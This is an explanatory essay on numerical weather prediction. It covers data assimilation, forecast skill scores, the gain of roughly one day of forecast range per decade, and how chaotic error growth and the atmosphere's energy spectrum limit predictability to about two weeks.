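# What weather forecasting shows about the returns to computing power and data in a chaotic system

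## What does a weather forecast compute, and how is its skill measured?

Numerical weather prediction uses computers to forecast the weather from measurements of the air and the equations that govern its motion. Weather services began to rely on it in the 1950s and 1960s. Since about 1980 the useful range of these forecasts has grown by roughly one day per decade, while computers became many orders of magnitude faster and satellites came to cover the globe. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the description of its present state grow until the forecast is useless. Most estimates put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. Because forecasters check their work against the real weather every day, they have an unusually long record of how much extra computing power and data improve prediction in a chaotic system. That record is evidence about how much further better instruments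 or greater intelligence could extend prediction in such systems.

### From measurements to a forecast

Meteorologists treat forecasting as an initial-value problem, in which they compute the atmosphere's future state from its current state and the laws by which it changes. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, by Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, lists these laws: the Navier–Stokes equations for a moving fluid (with a term for the Earth's rotation), the conservation of mass, the first law of thermodynamics and the ideal gas law. Together they determine how wind, pressure, density and temperature change over time.

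Nobody can solve these equations exactly for a real atmosphere, so a computer solves them approximately. The program divides the air into boxes, stores a few numbers for each box (temperature, wind, humidity and so on), and uses the equations to calculate what those numbers will be a short time later. It repeats the calculation from the new numbers until it reaches the time the forecaster wants. A forecast's lead time is the time between its start and the moment it describes. For example, a forecast that starts at noon on Monday and describes noon on Thursday has a lead time of three days.

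Grid spacing is the horizontal distance between neighbouring points. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that has issued global forecasts since 1979, now uses a spacing of 9 km and 137 vertical levels, according to ECMWF's history of its models. This gives more than 800 million boxes. According to the same history, there are 452 billion values across the 51 forecasts that the centre runs side by side, or nearly nine billion each.

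Even a 9 km grid is too coarse to capture many processes that affect the large-scale flow. A single thundercloud may be only a few kilometres across, and the turbulence that carries heat up from a warm field is far smaller. Models include such processes through parameterization, which uses approximate formulas to estimate their combined effect from the average conditions in each grid cell. A finer grid helps some of these formulas more than others. Bauer and colleagues point out that models treat radiation in much the same way at every grid spacing, whereas the formulas for deep convection (the tall, overturning motion in storm clouds) depend critically on the spacing.

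A forecast also needs a starting state. ECMWF takes in around 800 million observations a day, according to its *Reanalysis* (2026), but they cover the globe unevenly, contain errors, and often come from satellites that measure radiation rather than temperature or wind. Forecast centres therefore use data assimilation, a procedure that combines the new observations with a short earlier forecast. The result, called the analysis, is the best estimate of the atmosphere's present state and the starting point for the next forecast.

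Suppose the short forecast gives 10 °C at some place, with a typical error of 1 degree, and an instrument there reads 12 °C, with a typical error of 2 degrees. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate weights each value by the inverse of its squared typical error, so the forecast counts four times as much as the reading. The resulting analysis is 10.4 °C, with a typical error of about 0.9 degrees, which is smaller than the error of either source.

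Real systems do this for about a billion numbers at once. ECMWF's history of its data assimilation describes four-dimensional variational assimilation, the method the centre adopted in 1997. The computer takes a trial state at the start of a 12-hour window, runs the model through the window, and calculates a penalty. The penalty mainly measures how far the trial state departs from the earlier forecast and how badly the run fits the observations made during the window. The computer then adjusts the trial state to reduce the penalty. Because the model links each place and hour to the next, a wind measurement over one ocean at 3 a.m. can correct the analysis somewhere else at 9 a.m.

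Old analyses are an inconsistent record of past weather because the model that produced them kept changing. ECMWF updates its model once or twice a year, and each update can leave a jump in the archive, according to the centre's training course on reanalysis. A reanalysis avoids these jumps by running one fixed assimilation system over decades of old observations. The best known, ERA5, starts in 1940 and continues to within five days of the present, according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*. Earlier years still have fewer observations, so ERA5 is less certain for 1950 than for 2020.

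### The first forecasts

Scientists planned to forecast the weather by calculation before there were computers. By about 1890 the American meteorologist Cleveland Abbe had recognised that meteorology was essentially the physics of fluids and heat applied to the atmosphere. Soon afterwards the Norwegian Vilhelm Bjerknes set out the two steps that forecasters still follow, which are to determine the present state of the atmosphere from observations and then calculate how it will change. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand for two points in central Europe and published the result in 1922. *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (Lynch, 2007) recounts that he calculated a rise in surface pressure of 145 hPa in six hours, when the actual pressure hardly changed. (Average pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa.) Lynch later repeated the calculation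 on a computer and also got 145 hPa. When he filtered the starting data so that wind and pressure were in balance, the same method gave a change of less than 1 hPa, which showed that the error came from Richardson's starting data and not his method.

A group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton made the first computer forecasts in 1950, using ENIAC, an early electronic computer in Maryland. Charney, Fjortoft and von Neumann (1950), in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, presented four 24-hour forecasts that started from real data. Their model had only one layer and one equation, which states that a parcel of air keeps its total spin (its own plus the Earth's) as it moves. The grid had 270 points some 700 km apart, according to History of Information's *Jule Charney, Agnar Fjörtoff & John von Neumann Report the First Weather Forecast by Electronic Computer*.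 Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute and described weather that had already happened, but the large-scale flow was recognisably right. Real-time forecasting began in Stockholm. Bengtsson, Gustafsson and colleagues (2016), in *The Meteorological Auto Code (MAC) and Numerical Weather Prediction (NWP) at SMHI*, date the first operational forecast to 1954, as do most accounts. Fleming, in *Calling computers names in Swedish*, dates it to March 1953 and adds that the computer finished about 90 minutes before the weather it was predicting.

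### Scoring a forecast

The standard field for scoring large-scale forecasts is the 500 hPa height, the altitude at which pressure falls to 500 hPa, about half its surface value. This altitude averages about 5.5 km. A map of this field clearly shows the troughs and ridges of the large atmospheric waves, and outside the tropics the wind at that level blows roughly along the lines of equal height.

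The simplest score is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the forecast and the analysis across all grid points. For 500 hPa height, the error is in metres. An error of 50 m may be poor in a calm summer but good in a stormy winter, so the score needs a baseline. The usual baseline is climatology, the long-term average for the place and season. Anyone can issue climatology as a forecast without knowing the current weather, so a forecast has skill only if its error is smaller than climatology's.

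The anomaly correlation builds this baseline into the score. An anomaly is a departure from climatology, and the anomaly correlation measures how well the pattern of forecast anomalies matches the pattern of observed ones. Take five places from north to south, with invented heights in metres:

| Place | Climatology | Observed | Forecast | Observed anomaly | Forecast anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
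| A | 5,200 | 5,260 | 5,240 | +60 | +40 |
| B | 5,300 | 5,320 | 5,350 | +20 | +50 |
| C | 5,400 | 5,360 | 5,330 | −40 | −70 |
| D | 5,500 | 5,420 | 5,460 | −80 | −40 |
| E | 5,600 | 5,640 | 5,620 | +40 | +20 |

Multiply the two anomalies at each place and add the products:

2,400 + 1,000 + 2,800 + 3,200 + 800 = 10,200

Then add up the squares of each column of anomalies, which gives 13,600 for the observed and 11,000 for the forecast. The anomaly correlation is the first sum divided by the square root of the product of the other two:

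10,200 / √(13,600 × 11,000) ≈ 0.83

Forecast centres do the same over thousands of points, weighting each by area. A perfectly matching pattern gives +1, an unrelated pattern gives 0, and an exactly reversed pattern gives −1.

Subtracting climatology matters a great deal. Without this step, the climatology and observed columns have a correlation of 0.93 with no forecasting at all, because pressure surfaces are higher towards the equator in both. Seasonal variations inflate a raw correlation in the same way, which is the reason ECMWF's user guide (2015) gives for working with anomalies.

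The two scores measure different faults. The invented forecast has a root-mean-square error of 29 m, against 52 m for climatology. Halving every forecast anomaly raises the error to 35 m but leaves the anomaly correlation at 0.83, because the pattern has not changed. At long lead times, a model with too little variation can instead have a lower root-mean-square error than a realistic one, because when the forecast pattern is wrong, small anomalies miss by less than large ones. According to ECMWF, a forecast can also have a good anomaly correlation but a bad root-mean-square error when a stationary high blocks the usual westerly flow.

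By convention a forecast counts as useful while its anomaly correlation is above 0.6, and as highly accurate above 0.8. The lower threshold came from experience: forecasters found that at about 0.6 the predicted positions of large weather systems stop being of practical value. Some algebra shows how demanding each threshold is. If forecast and observed anomalies have the same typical size A and neither is biased, then

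root-mean-square error = A × √(2 × (1 − anomaly correlation))

Climatology always forecasts an anomaly of zero, so its error is A. At a correlation of 0.8 the forecast's error is 0.63 A, and at 0.6 it is 0.89 A, only about a tenth lower than climatology's. The two errors are equal at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of zero the forecast's error is 1.41 A, so a realistic-looking forecast for a date far in the future does worse than climatology. On the last day of its useful range, a forecast therefore still carries some information about the large-scale pattern. ECMWF's current user guide puts that last day at around day 8 or 9 for a single forecast.

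Measuring skill by the 500 hPa height also makes forecasts look better than they would to someone planning a harvest. This height is smooth, varies over thousands of kilometres, and lies well above hills and coastlines. If a large low-pressure system passes 100 km from its predicted track, the forecast height is still nearly right almost everywhere, but a band of heavy rain 50 km wide may miss the town that had prepared for it. Rain also depends on cloud processes that the model can only parameterize, and surface wind depends on friction and local terrain. A single equation without moisture gave a recognisable forecast of 500 hPa flow in 1950, but according to Lynch, the UK Met Office's first useful rain forecasts came from a ten-level model introduced in 1972. The 500 hPa record is a good measure of progress because it is long and consistent, but the number of days of skill it shows does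 not apply to rain or surface wind.

### Chaos and the two kinds of predictability

A system is chaotic if two almost identical starting states lead, under the same laws, to very different later states. An atmosphere started twice from exactly the same state would produce the same weather both times, but no set of instruments can measure that state exactly, so every forecast starts with errors that grow. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré recognised early in the twentieth century that this sensitivity might limit forecasts, and the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz founded chaos theory while trying to quantify how predictable the atmosphere is. The faster the errors grow, the more accurately the starting state must be measured to extend a useful forecast by a day.

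Forecasts go wrong for two reasons. Initial-condition error is the difference between the analysis and the true state of the atmosphere. Model error is the forecast error that would remain if the starting state were perfect, and it comes from the finite grid and imperfect parameterizations. Chaos magnifies both, because a small mistake the model makes in its first hour grows just as a small mistake in the analysis does.

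Errors in the starting state and errors in the model are hard to separate in practice. Bauer and colleagues describe a six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 that misplaced a large atmospheric wave over Europe. The wave traced back to the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations are scarce. In a rerun that held the model close to the analysis in that region, the error over Europe six days later was about half as large. The researchers take this to show how far the effects of the starting state can reach. But holding the region to the analysis throughout the run also removed any errors the model would have made there, so better initial data may not account for the whole improvement. The analysis also contains some model error, since data assimilation relies on a short forecast from the same model.

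This distinction gives the question "how far ahead can one forecast?" two meanings. Practical predictability is how far ahead one can forecast with present models and observations. It increases as models and observations improve, and anyone can read it from the daily scores. Intrinsic predictability is how far ahead one could forecast with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect observations. No one has either, so researchers infer it from theory or from experiments with imperfect models. The gap between the two is how much further ahead better technology could let us forecast. Both depend on what is being forecast. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events and at one to two weeks for accurate and reliable forecasts of high-impact weather.

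## How much further ahead do forecasts see than they did in 1980?

Forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, according to Bauer and colleagues. For example, a six-day forecast in 2015 was about as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. They base this rate on the anomaly correlation of 500 hPa height from 1981 to the early 2010s, which they plot for lead times of three, five, seven and ten days, separately for the northern and southern hemispheres outside the tropics.

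Southern forecasts improved more than northern ones over the whole period because they started well behind and caught up after 1999, when forecast centres learned to make better use of satellite data. Simmons and Hollingsworth (2002) examined three global forecasting systems and found that northern forecasts of sea-level pressure and 500 hPa height had gained about one day of range in a decade. Southern forecasts had gained about as much in three years.

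Comparisons over longer periods give similar rates. Alley, Emanuel and Zhang (2019) judged a modern five-day forecast to be as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 1980, a gain of four days in 39 years. According to an Our World in Data article that Human Progress quotes, the UK Met Office reports a gain of three days in 30 years, so that it now predicts the weather four days ahead as well as it once predicted the next day's. In a presentation for its fiftieth anniversary, ECMWF said its seven-day forecast in 2020 was as accurate as its five-day forecast in 2000.

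Some of this agreement comes from repetition. Two of the 2015 review's three authors worked at ECMWF, and other organisations, such as the Belgian science policy office (BELSPO, 2024), repeat the centre's own comparison. On the same page, BELSPO describes the forecasts of the 1980s as generally reliable for only two to three days. Comparing that with today's useful range of eight or nine days would suggest a gain of about six days, but BELSPO gives no threshold for "reliable", so the two numbers may measure different things.

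### Days gained and error removed

A gain of one day means that today's three-day forecast is as accurate as a two-day forecast was ten years ago. Because errors grow as a forecast runs, each extra day gained removes a share of the remaining error, so the reduction in metres gets smaller each time.

Suppose, for illustration, that errors double every two days. The error on day 2 is then 71% of the error on day 3, so each day gained multiplies the three-day error by 0.71. Suppose also that observed anomalies have a typical size of 100 m and that the three-day forecast begins with an anomaly correlation of 0.80. Four decades of steady progress would look like this:

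| Days gained | Three-day error (m) | Error removed by the latest day gained (m) | Anomaly correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.2 | – | 0.800 |
| 1 | 44.7 | 18.5 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 31.6 | 13.1 | 0.950 |
| 3 | 22.4 | 9.2 | 0.975 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 0.988 |

The fourth day gained removes only about a third as many metres of error as the first, and raises the correlation by little more than 0.01, compared with 0.10 for the first. The range of the forecasts was still growing as fast as ever, but someone who looked only at three-day errors would conclude that progress was running out. ECMWF plots these correlations on a non-uniform scale because the later improvements at short range would be hard to see on an ordinary one.

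At longer lead times errors grow more slowly, so the same percentage cut in error is worth more days. With errors that double every two days, a 10% cut is worth about 0.3 of a day. For rain in the medium range, Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, equate a cut of about 10% with half a day to a full day. (The cut in question is the advantage of ECMWF's machine-learning model over its physics-based one.)

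*Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports that ECMWF's five-day errors have fallen by 40% since 1985, both for 500 hPa height and for temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up. If forecasts had gained four days in those four decades, today's five-day error would equal the one-day error of 1985. For a 40% fall to match that gain, errors in 1985 must have grown by only about 14% a day between day 1 and day 5. If they doubled every two days instead, a 40% fall would be worth only about a day and a half.

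The true gain at day 5 is probably between those two values, since errors grow more slowly as they become large. One day per decade is therefore a fair round figure for the medium range as a whole, but it may be too high for forecasts that must be as accurate as today's five-day forecast. The claim that a five-day forecast now is as accurate as a one-day forecast in 1980 seems to overstate the improvement for these two fields.

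### Has the pace held?

ECMWF's main score for its single forecast is the lead time at which the anomaly correlation of 500 hPa height falls below 0.8. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, found that this lead time had stayed high over the latest year but had not clearly improved. One reason they give is that the weather is easier to predict in some years than in others, which can hide a small gain. The other is that the single forecast has improved somewhat less than the ensemble, the set of 51 forecasts that ECMWF starts from slightly different states to estimate probabilities.

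Root-mean-square error gives a better picture. In the year to July 2025, the error of the six-day forecast of 500 hPa height was the lowest on record in both hemispheres. Haiden and colleagues compare it with the error of persistence, a forecast that leaves today's weather map unchanged for six days. The error of persistence had fallen slightly in the south, so calmer weather probably helped there. It had risen in the north, so the forecast improved there even though the weather was changing more.

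To separate better forecasts from easier weather more thoroughly, ECMWF also runs forecasts with the fixed system behind ERA5, its reanalysis. Predictable weather improves both sets of scores, while an upgrade to the main model improves only that model's scores. A chart in ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* shows that, by this comparison, skill rose between 2009 and 2025 for wind, temperature, 500 hPa height and sea-level pressure. In 2025 the ensemble's advantage over ERA5 at day 5 was the largest so far. The advantage for 500 hPa height at day 10 was also a record, though scores at that range vary more from year to year.

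The ensemble had been improving before then. *ECMWF forecast performance* (Haiden, 2024) reported new highs in the lead times at which the ensemble's skill in predicting 850 hPa temperature falls to 50% and to 25%. WeatherQuest's *Weather forecasting* puts the ensemble's gain at around 1.5 days per decade and compares today's nine-day ensemble forecast with the five-day forecast of 1998. It credits ECMWF for the figure but does not say which score or threshold the figure is based on, so the figure is weak evidence for a faster pace. According to ECMWF's user guide, the ensemble average stays useful until about day 10, a day or two longer than the single forecast.

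Progress has stalled before. In ECMWF's anniversary book (ECMWF, 2025), David Burridge, who directed the centre from 1991 to 2004, recalls that improvements had become small by the late 1980s and that some members of its council began to question its research. Major gains followed after 1997, but progress stalled again at the end of 2009. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, 2013) reported that the northern hemisphere score had not risen for more than three years, although ECMWF had introduced several new versions of its model and each had done better in tests.

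A few flat years are poor evidence that forecasts are approaching a limit. ECMWF's comparison of 2000 with 2020 supports a gain of one day per decade up to 2020. Physics-based forecasts have continued to improve since then. The single forecast's main score shows no increase in the pace of improvement, which may have slowed, but the ensemble has a stronger record.

ECMWF's upgrade of November 2024 shows how much forecasts can improve in a good year. In tests before the upgrade, run from more than 400 starting dates between June 2022 and August 2024, the new ensemble scored better than the old one in 73% of comparisons across variables, heights and lead times. Haiden and Chevallier report that it improved medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent, and call this the largest gain in the ensemble's upper-air scores from a single upgrade since 2011. In the same article, ECMWF's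 advisory committee calls it only the largest since an upgrade "several years ago". The two assessments may be based on different scores.

An improvement of several percent probably extends useful forecasts by a few tenths of a day at most. At the long-term rate of one day per decade, forecasts gain a tenth of a day each year, so this unusually successful upgrade delivered perhaps one to a few years of normal progress. ECMWF introduced the next version in May 2026, too late for the 2025 evaluation.

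These figures come from ECMWF, the leading centre. Haiden and colleagues estimate that its physics-based forecast is about a third of a day ahead of those of other global centres in the northern hemisphere, which is roughly three years of progress at the long-term rate. Machine-learning models are ahead of ECMWF's physics-based forecast by about the same margin.

### Rain, surface temperature and hurricanes

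The range of a rain forecast depends heavily on the skill threshold used to measure it. For ECMWF's single forecast, a skill score for 24-hour rainfall drops below 45% three to four days ahead. For the ensemble, a different score drops below 10% at about seven days. ECMWF chose these thresholds to track skill at those lead times, so a single rain forecast can still be useful after day 4, and a lower threshold would give a longer range. The direction of change is more informative than the number of days, and rain forecasts have improved more slowly than other forecasts. The November 2024 upgrade improved them by only 0.5–1%. The advisory committee also noted that scores for heavy summer rain over Europe had been fairly stagnant for some time before they began to improve.

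Forecasts of surface temperature have improved more slowly than forecasts of the large-scale flow. According to Haiden, the five-day error in surface temperature fell by 25% over 30 years, or about 1% a year. The 40% fall for the upper-air fields since 1985 is about 1.3% a year. Part of the gap arises because forecasters check upper-air forecasts against ECMWF's own analysis but usually check surface forecasts against weather stations. A station measures the air at one spot, whereas the model gives an average over a grid cell several kilometres wide, so some difference would remain even with a perfect model.

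The share of ensemble temperature forecasts with large errors has fallen from about 7% to 3% in 20 years. Haiden and colleagues count an error as large when the ensemble's score, which measures how far the whole set of forecasts lies from the observed temperature, exceeds 5 °C. Forecasts have therefore improved more for users who mainly worry about large errors than the average error suggests.

Gains in surface forecasts can also fade quickly with lead time. In northern winters, the November 2024 upgrade improved the ensemble's temperature score by 11% on day 1 but 2% on day 10. For wind speed near the ground, the gain fell from 12% to 6%. Much of the improvement came from better treatment of the land surface and adding temperature readings near the ground to the analysis. Such changes help most in the first few days, before errors in the large-scale flow become the main source of error.

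For hurricanes and other tropical cyclones, ECMWF measures the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. The average three-day error has fallen to slightly below 150 km, its lowest value so far. Haiden and colleagues attribute this partly to recent upgrades and partly to a season in which storms were easier to predict. Relative to ERA5, position errors have stayed roughly constant for the last few years, and the five-day error shows no comparable improvement.

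Some storms can be predicted much further ahead. Hurricane Sandy turned west into the US coast in October 2012, an unusual path that ECMWF predicted eight days ahead, according to Bauer and colleagues. Alan Thorpe, the centre's director at the time, recalls in the anniversary book that the ensemble showed a significant probability of a severe windstorm in the north-eastern United States 9.5 days before landfall, when Sandy had not yet formed. But Sandy shows only what was possible in one weather situation, so the average error is a better guide to how well the next storm will be forecast.

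### Differences between regions

Forecast skill also varies widely between places at the same latitude or in the same season. Haiden compared five-day forecasts of surface temperature in 2025 for the US Midwest and Siberia:

| | US Midwest | Siberia |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of temperature anomalies | 5.89 °C | 7.07 °C |
| Root-mean-square error | 2.74 °C | 4.74 °C |
| Error as a share of typical anomaly | 0.47 | 0.67 |
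| Anomaly correlation | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Siberian temperatures vary 20% more than Midwestern ones, but the forecast error is about 70% larger. With a threshold of 0.8, the five-day forecast would therefore count as highly accurate in the Midwest but not in Siberia. The largest Siberian errors come in winter, especially during severe cold, when the model tends to predict temperatures that are too high.

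In the tropics, ECMWF scores wind instead of 500 hPa height. Five-day wind errors near the bottom of the atmosphere also reached a new monthly low there in 2025. The November 2024 upgrade had more mixed effects in the tropics than elsewhere, and some scores became worse, particularly when ECMWF checked the forecasts against its own analyses.

Haiden also tested how closely errors in surface temperature follow errors in 850 hPa temperature, which depends more on the large-scale flow. Errors at 850 hPa account for almost 60% of the variation in surface errors in the Midwest by day 10, but almost none of it in Siberia in the first few days. Better prediction of the large-scale flow can therefore improve a ten-day temperature forecast in the Midwest much more than a two-day forecast in Siberia.

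## Why does each extra day require a much smaller starting error?

Forecast errors grow by multiplication, so each extra day of range requires dividing the starting error again. If small errors double at a fixed rate, more accurate analyses of the starting state can extend forecasts to any lead time, though the resources required rise steeply. If errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones, as they seem to in the real atmosphere, each further cut in the starting error by the same factor adds less time, and the forecast range has a finite limit.

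### Errors that double at a fixed rate

Suppose that a small error doubles every d days. An error that starts at E₀ then has this size after t days:

E = E₀ × 2^(t/d)

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate. Solving for t gives the range:

range = d × log₂(tolerable error / starting error)

Halving the starting error adds 1 to the logarithm and therefore adds d days. The tenth halving buys as many days as the first.

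With a doubling time of 1.5 days, cutting the starting error tenfold adds about 5 days to the forecast range (1.5 × 3.32), and cutting it a thousandfold adds about 15. The formula sets no limit on the range, but the required accuracy soon becomes extreme. One extra day requires a 37% cut in the starting error. Ten extra days require an error about a hundredth as large, and twenty require one about a ten-thousandth as large. If better starting states alone had produced four decades of progress at one day per decade, the starting error would have had to fall by 84%.

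Studies of chaos often give the growth rate as a Lyapunov time, the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.72. The Lyapunov time is the doubling time divided by 0.69, so a doubling time of 1.5 days corresponds to a Lyapunov time of 2.2 days.

Errors multiply mainly because of advection, the transport of heat, moisture and momentum by moving air. Lorenz (1975) considered advection the most important cause of unpredictability. A small error in the wind puts warm air in the wrong place, which changes the pressure pattern and makes the error in the wind larger an hour later.

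The kind of chaos most people have heard of is the kind in which small errors double at a fixed rate. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) reduced convection in a layer of fluid to three equations and calculated how their solutions change over time. All the solutions were unstable, and almost none ever repeated. He also proved that the two properties go together. If nearby states always stayed close together, a system that returned very close to an earlier state would follow its earlier path from then on, and so repeat itself. A system that keeps returning close to earlier states without ever repeating must therefore separate states that start close together.

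Lorenz's proof assumes that later states depend continuously on the starting state, so as the starting error shrinks toward zero, the forecast error at any fixed lead time does too. For any lead time, some starting error is therefore small enough to give an accurate forecast. Chaos of this kind sets no maximum forecast range, although longer forecasts need a much smaller starting error.

### Errors near their maximum size

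No real error can keep doubling. Once a forecast map has nothing in common with the real one, its error equals the typical difference between two maps picked at random, and it stops growing. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, represented this with the equation

dE/dt = aE − bE²

While the error E is small, the first term dominates and the error grows exponentially at rate a. As E increases, the second term slows the growth, which stops when E reaches its maximum, a/b. In the solution, the ratio E / (maximum error − E), rather than E itself, doubles every d days, where d = 0.69/a.

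To measure d, Lorenz used 100 days of ECMWF forecasts from the winter of 1980–81. For each date, the archive held an analysis and a slightly different forecast made the day before. Running the model for one more day from each gives a one-day and a two-day forecast for the following date, and ECMWF had already made both. The archive therefore amounted to a large set of twin experiments, in which the same model runs from two almost identical starting states.

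The smallest average difference in 500 hPa height was 25 m, and it took about 3.5 days to double. Lorenz's best-fitting curve has a maximum error of 110 m and a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors. The two doubling times are consistent because growth on the curve slows as the error approaches its maximum. On the curve, the error divided by the gap between the error and its maximum doubles every 2.4 days. Growth from 25 to 50 m raises this ratio from 25/85 to 50/60, a 2.8-fold increase, which takes 3.6 days.

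An anomaly correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error of 63% of the maximum, or about 70 m. Lorenz's values give the following ranges for a perfect model:

| Starting error (m) | Useful range (days) | Days gained by the latest halving |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.1 | – |
| 12.5 | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| 6.3 | 11.6 | 2.6 |
| 3.1 | 14.1 | 2.5 |

The first halving of the starting error adds more than 2.4 days because large errors grow more slowly than small ones. The gain from each later halving settles at 2.4 days, so this curve has no upper limit either.

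Lorenz did not think forecasters could gain those days so easily. Estimates of the doubling time had tended to fall as models gained detail, from four or five days in the mid-1960s to three in 1969 and 2.4 in his own study. A three-day doubling time seemed to mean that halving observation errors would add three days to a forecast, which he called "a rather costly but not impossible task". But the models left out squall lines, thunderstorms and dust whirls, in which errors double within hours or minutes, and no regular observing network is likely to record such features in detail over the whole globe. Even if observers measured the larger scales perfectly, errors in the smaller ones would spread and, after a day or so, cause large-scale errors about as big as those that already came from inadequate observations.

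### Errors that spread from small eddies to large ones

Lorenz had worked out this argument thirteen years earlier in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), which considered a fluid whose large eddies contain smaller and smaller ones. He proposed that two almost identical states of such a fluid become as different as two random states within a finite time, and that reducing the starting error cannot lengthen this time. In his model, forecasts could reach about an hour ahead for cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest scales of motion.

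*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) points out that the three equations of 1963 cannot show this effect because they do not describe how motions of different sizes interact. In a 1972 talk, Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He was explaining the 1969 result, although most popular accounts link the butterfly to the 1963 equations.

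The size of the effect depends on the energy spectrum, which describes how the wind's kinetic energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. The spectrum is a function of the wavenumber k, which doubles when eddy size halves. In a −5/3 spectrum, which is typical of three-dimensional turbulence, the energy per unit of wavenumber is proportional to k^(−5/3).

An error in small eddies needs some time to spoil eddies twice as large. ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017) estimates that time from the units alone. If E(k) is the energy per unit of wavenumber, the only combination of k and E(k) that has units of time is

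time for one step ∝ k^(−3/2) × E(k)^(−1/2)

For a spectrum proportional to k^(−p), this becomes k^((p−3)/2), and for p = 5/3 it becomes k^(−2/3). Each halving of eddy size therefore multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. The eddies' speeds give the same number. In a −5/3 spectrum, an eddy half as large turns at 79% of the speed, so it crosses half the distance in 63% of the time.

Now suppose, for illustration, that an error takes 5 days to spread from eddies 2,000 km across to eddies 4,000 km across. It then takes 3.15 days to spread from 1,000 to 2,000 km, 1.98 days from 500 to 1,000 km, and so on. If the error starts in infinitely small eddies, the total is

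5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + ... = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Observers who measure ever smaller eddies perfectly push the starting error down to ever smaller scales. The table shows what they gain, with a −3 spectrum for comparison:

| Size of the eddies where the error starts | Days to reach 4,000 km, −5/3 spectrum | Days to reach 4,000 km, −3 spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 km | 5.00 | 5 |
| 1,000 km | 8.15 | 10 |
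| 500 km | 10.13 | 15 |
| 250 km | 11.38 | 20 |
| 125 km | 12.17 | 25 |
| 1 km | 13.46 | 60 |
| Infinitely small | 13.51 | No limit |

With a −5/3 spectrum, knowing the atmosphere perfectly down to scales of 1 km instead of 125 km extends the range of a useful forecast by 1.3 days. Also measuring every eddy smaller than 1 km would add little more than an hour.

Measuring the small eddies more accurately does not get forecasts past the ceiling. If errors in a small eddy double every ten minutes, cutting the starting error a thousandfold adds only about 100 minutes to the forecast, because that cut is about ten halvings. Under the simple law, the same cut added 15 days because every error doubled at the slow pace of the large weather systems.

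The figure of 13.5 days follows from choosing 5 days for the largest step, so it is not evidence for a two-week limit. Choosing 7 days with the same ratio of 0.63 would give 19 days. Palmer reaches 14 days by assuming instead that a current model is accurate for 7 days and that each finer grid adds half as much time as the previous one. The spectrum determines whether the total is finite, but researchers need forecasts and model experiments to estimate its size.

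### The spectrum of the real atmosphere

In a −3 spectrum, air in eddies half as large moves half as fast, so eddies of every size take equally long to turn. Each halving of scale therefore adds the same number of days to the forecast, and the total has no limit. The total is finite if the spectrum is shallower than −3 (p < 3) and unlimited otherwise.

The threshold revealed a weakness in Lorenz's 1969 calculation. He combined the equation for two-dimensional flow with a −5/3 spectrum, but such flow produces a −3 spectrum, for which his conclusion fails. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, repeated the calculation with equations that do produce a −5/3 spectrum and again found limited predictability. They found no limit with a −3 spectrum. The spectrum mattered much more than the equations, so Lorenz's mismatch had little effect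 on his result.

*Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) challenges Lorenz's picture directly, arguing that interactions among many eddies can make the large-scale motion more predictable. This argument also depends on two-dimensional flow. It may well be right for a two-dimensional fluid, but thunderstorms and other small-scale motions are not two-dimensional.

Aircraft measurements show that the atmosphere has both spectra. Durran and Gingrich (2014), in *Atmospheric Predictability*, place the change at wavelengths of around 400 km, where the slope shifts gradually from −5/3 at shorter wavelengths to −3 at longer ones. *Intrinsic versus Practical Limits of Atmospheric Predictability* connects the shallower slope with thunderstorms and similar clouds. In its simulations, adding strong moist convection changed the slope from −3 to about −5/3 at scales smaller than the large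 weather systems.

A forecaster who improves observations from the largest scales downwards therefore gains about the same amount from each halving of the scale until it reaches some 400 km, and less from each halving after that. By the arithmetic above, all the scales below 400 km add only 1.7 times as much as a single halving above it. The total gain is finite because only a few halvings separate the largest weather systems from 400 km.

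This calculation is cruder for large scales than for small ones. Storm systems outside the tropics draw their energy from the temperature contrast between warm and cold air (baroclinic instability), and errors in them can grow directly, without having to spread from one eddy size to the next. According to Durran and Gingrich, earlier simulations suggest that small-scale errors mainly disturb these storm systems, where they then grow quickly and cause most of the loss of large-scale predictability.

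The steep −3 range of the spectrum also makes the effect hard to see in present models. In a thesis on the predictability barrier, Leung found that in simplified turbulence models this range strongly damps error growth in the larger part of the −5/3 range. The fast growth may appear only when global models begin to resolve motions a few kilometres across. ECMWF's 9 km grid cannot represent such motions, so twin experiments with such models may overestimate how far ahead the real atmosphere can be forecast.

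### The "real butterfly effect" and what remains unproved

In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) give that name to Lorenz's finite limit to distinguish it from the ordinary sensitivity of the 1963 equations. The limit seems to contradict the equations of motion. They are deterministic, so a computer with an infinitely fine grid and a perfect starting state should be able to forecast forever.

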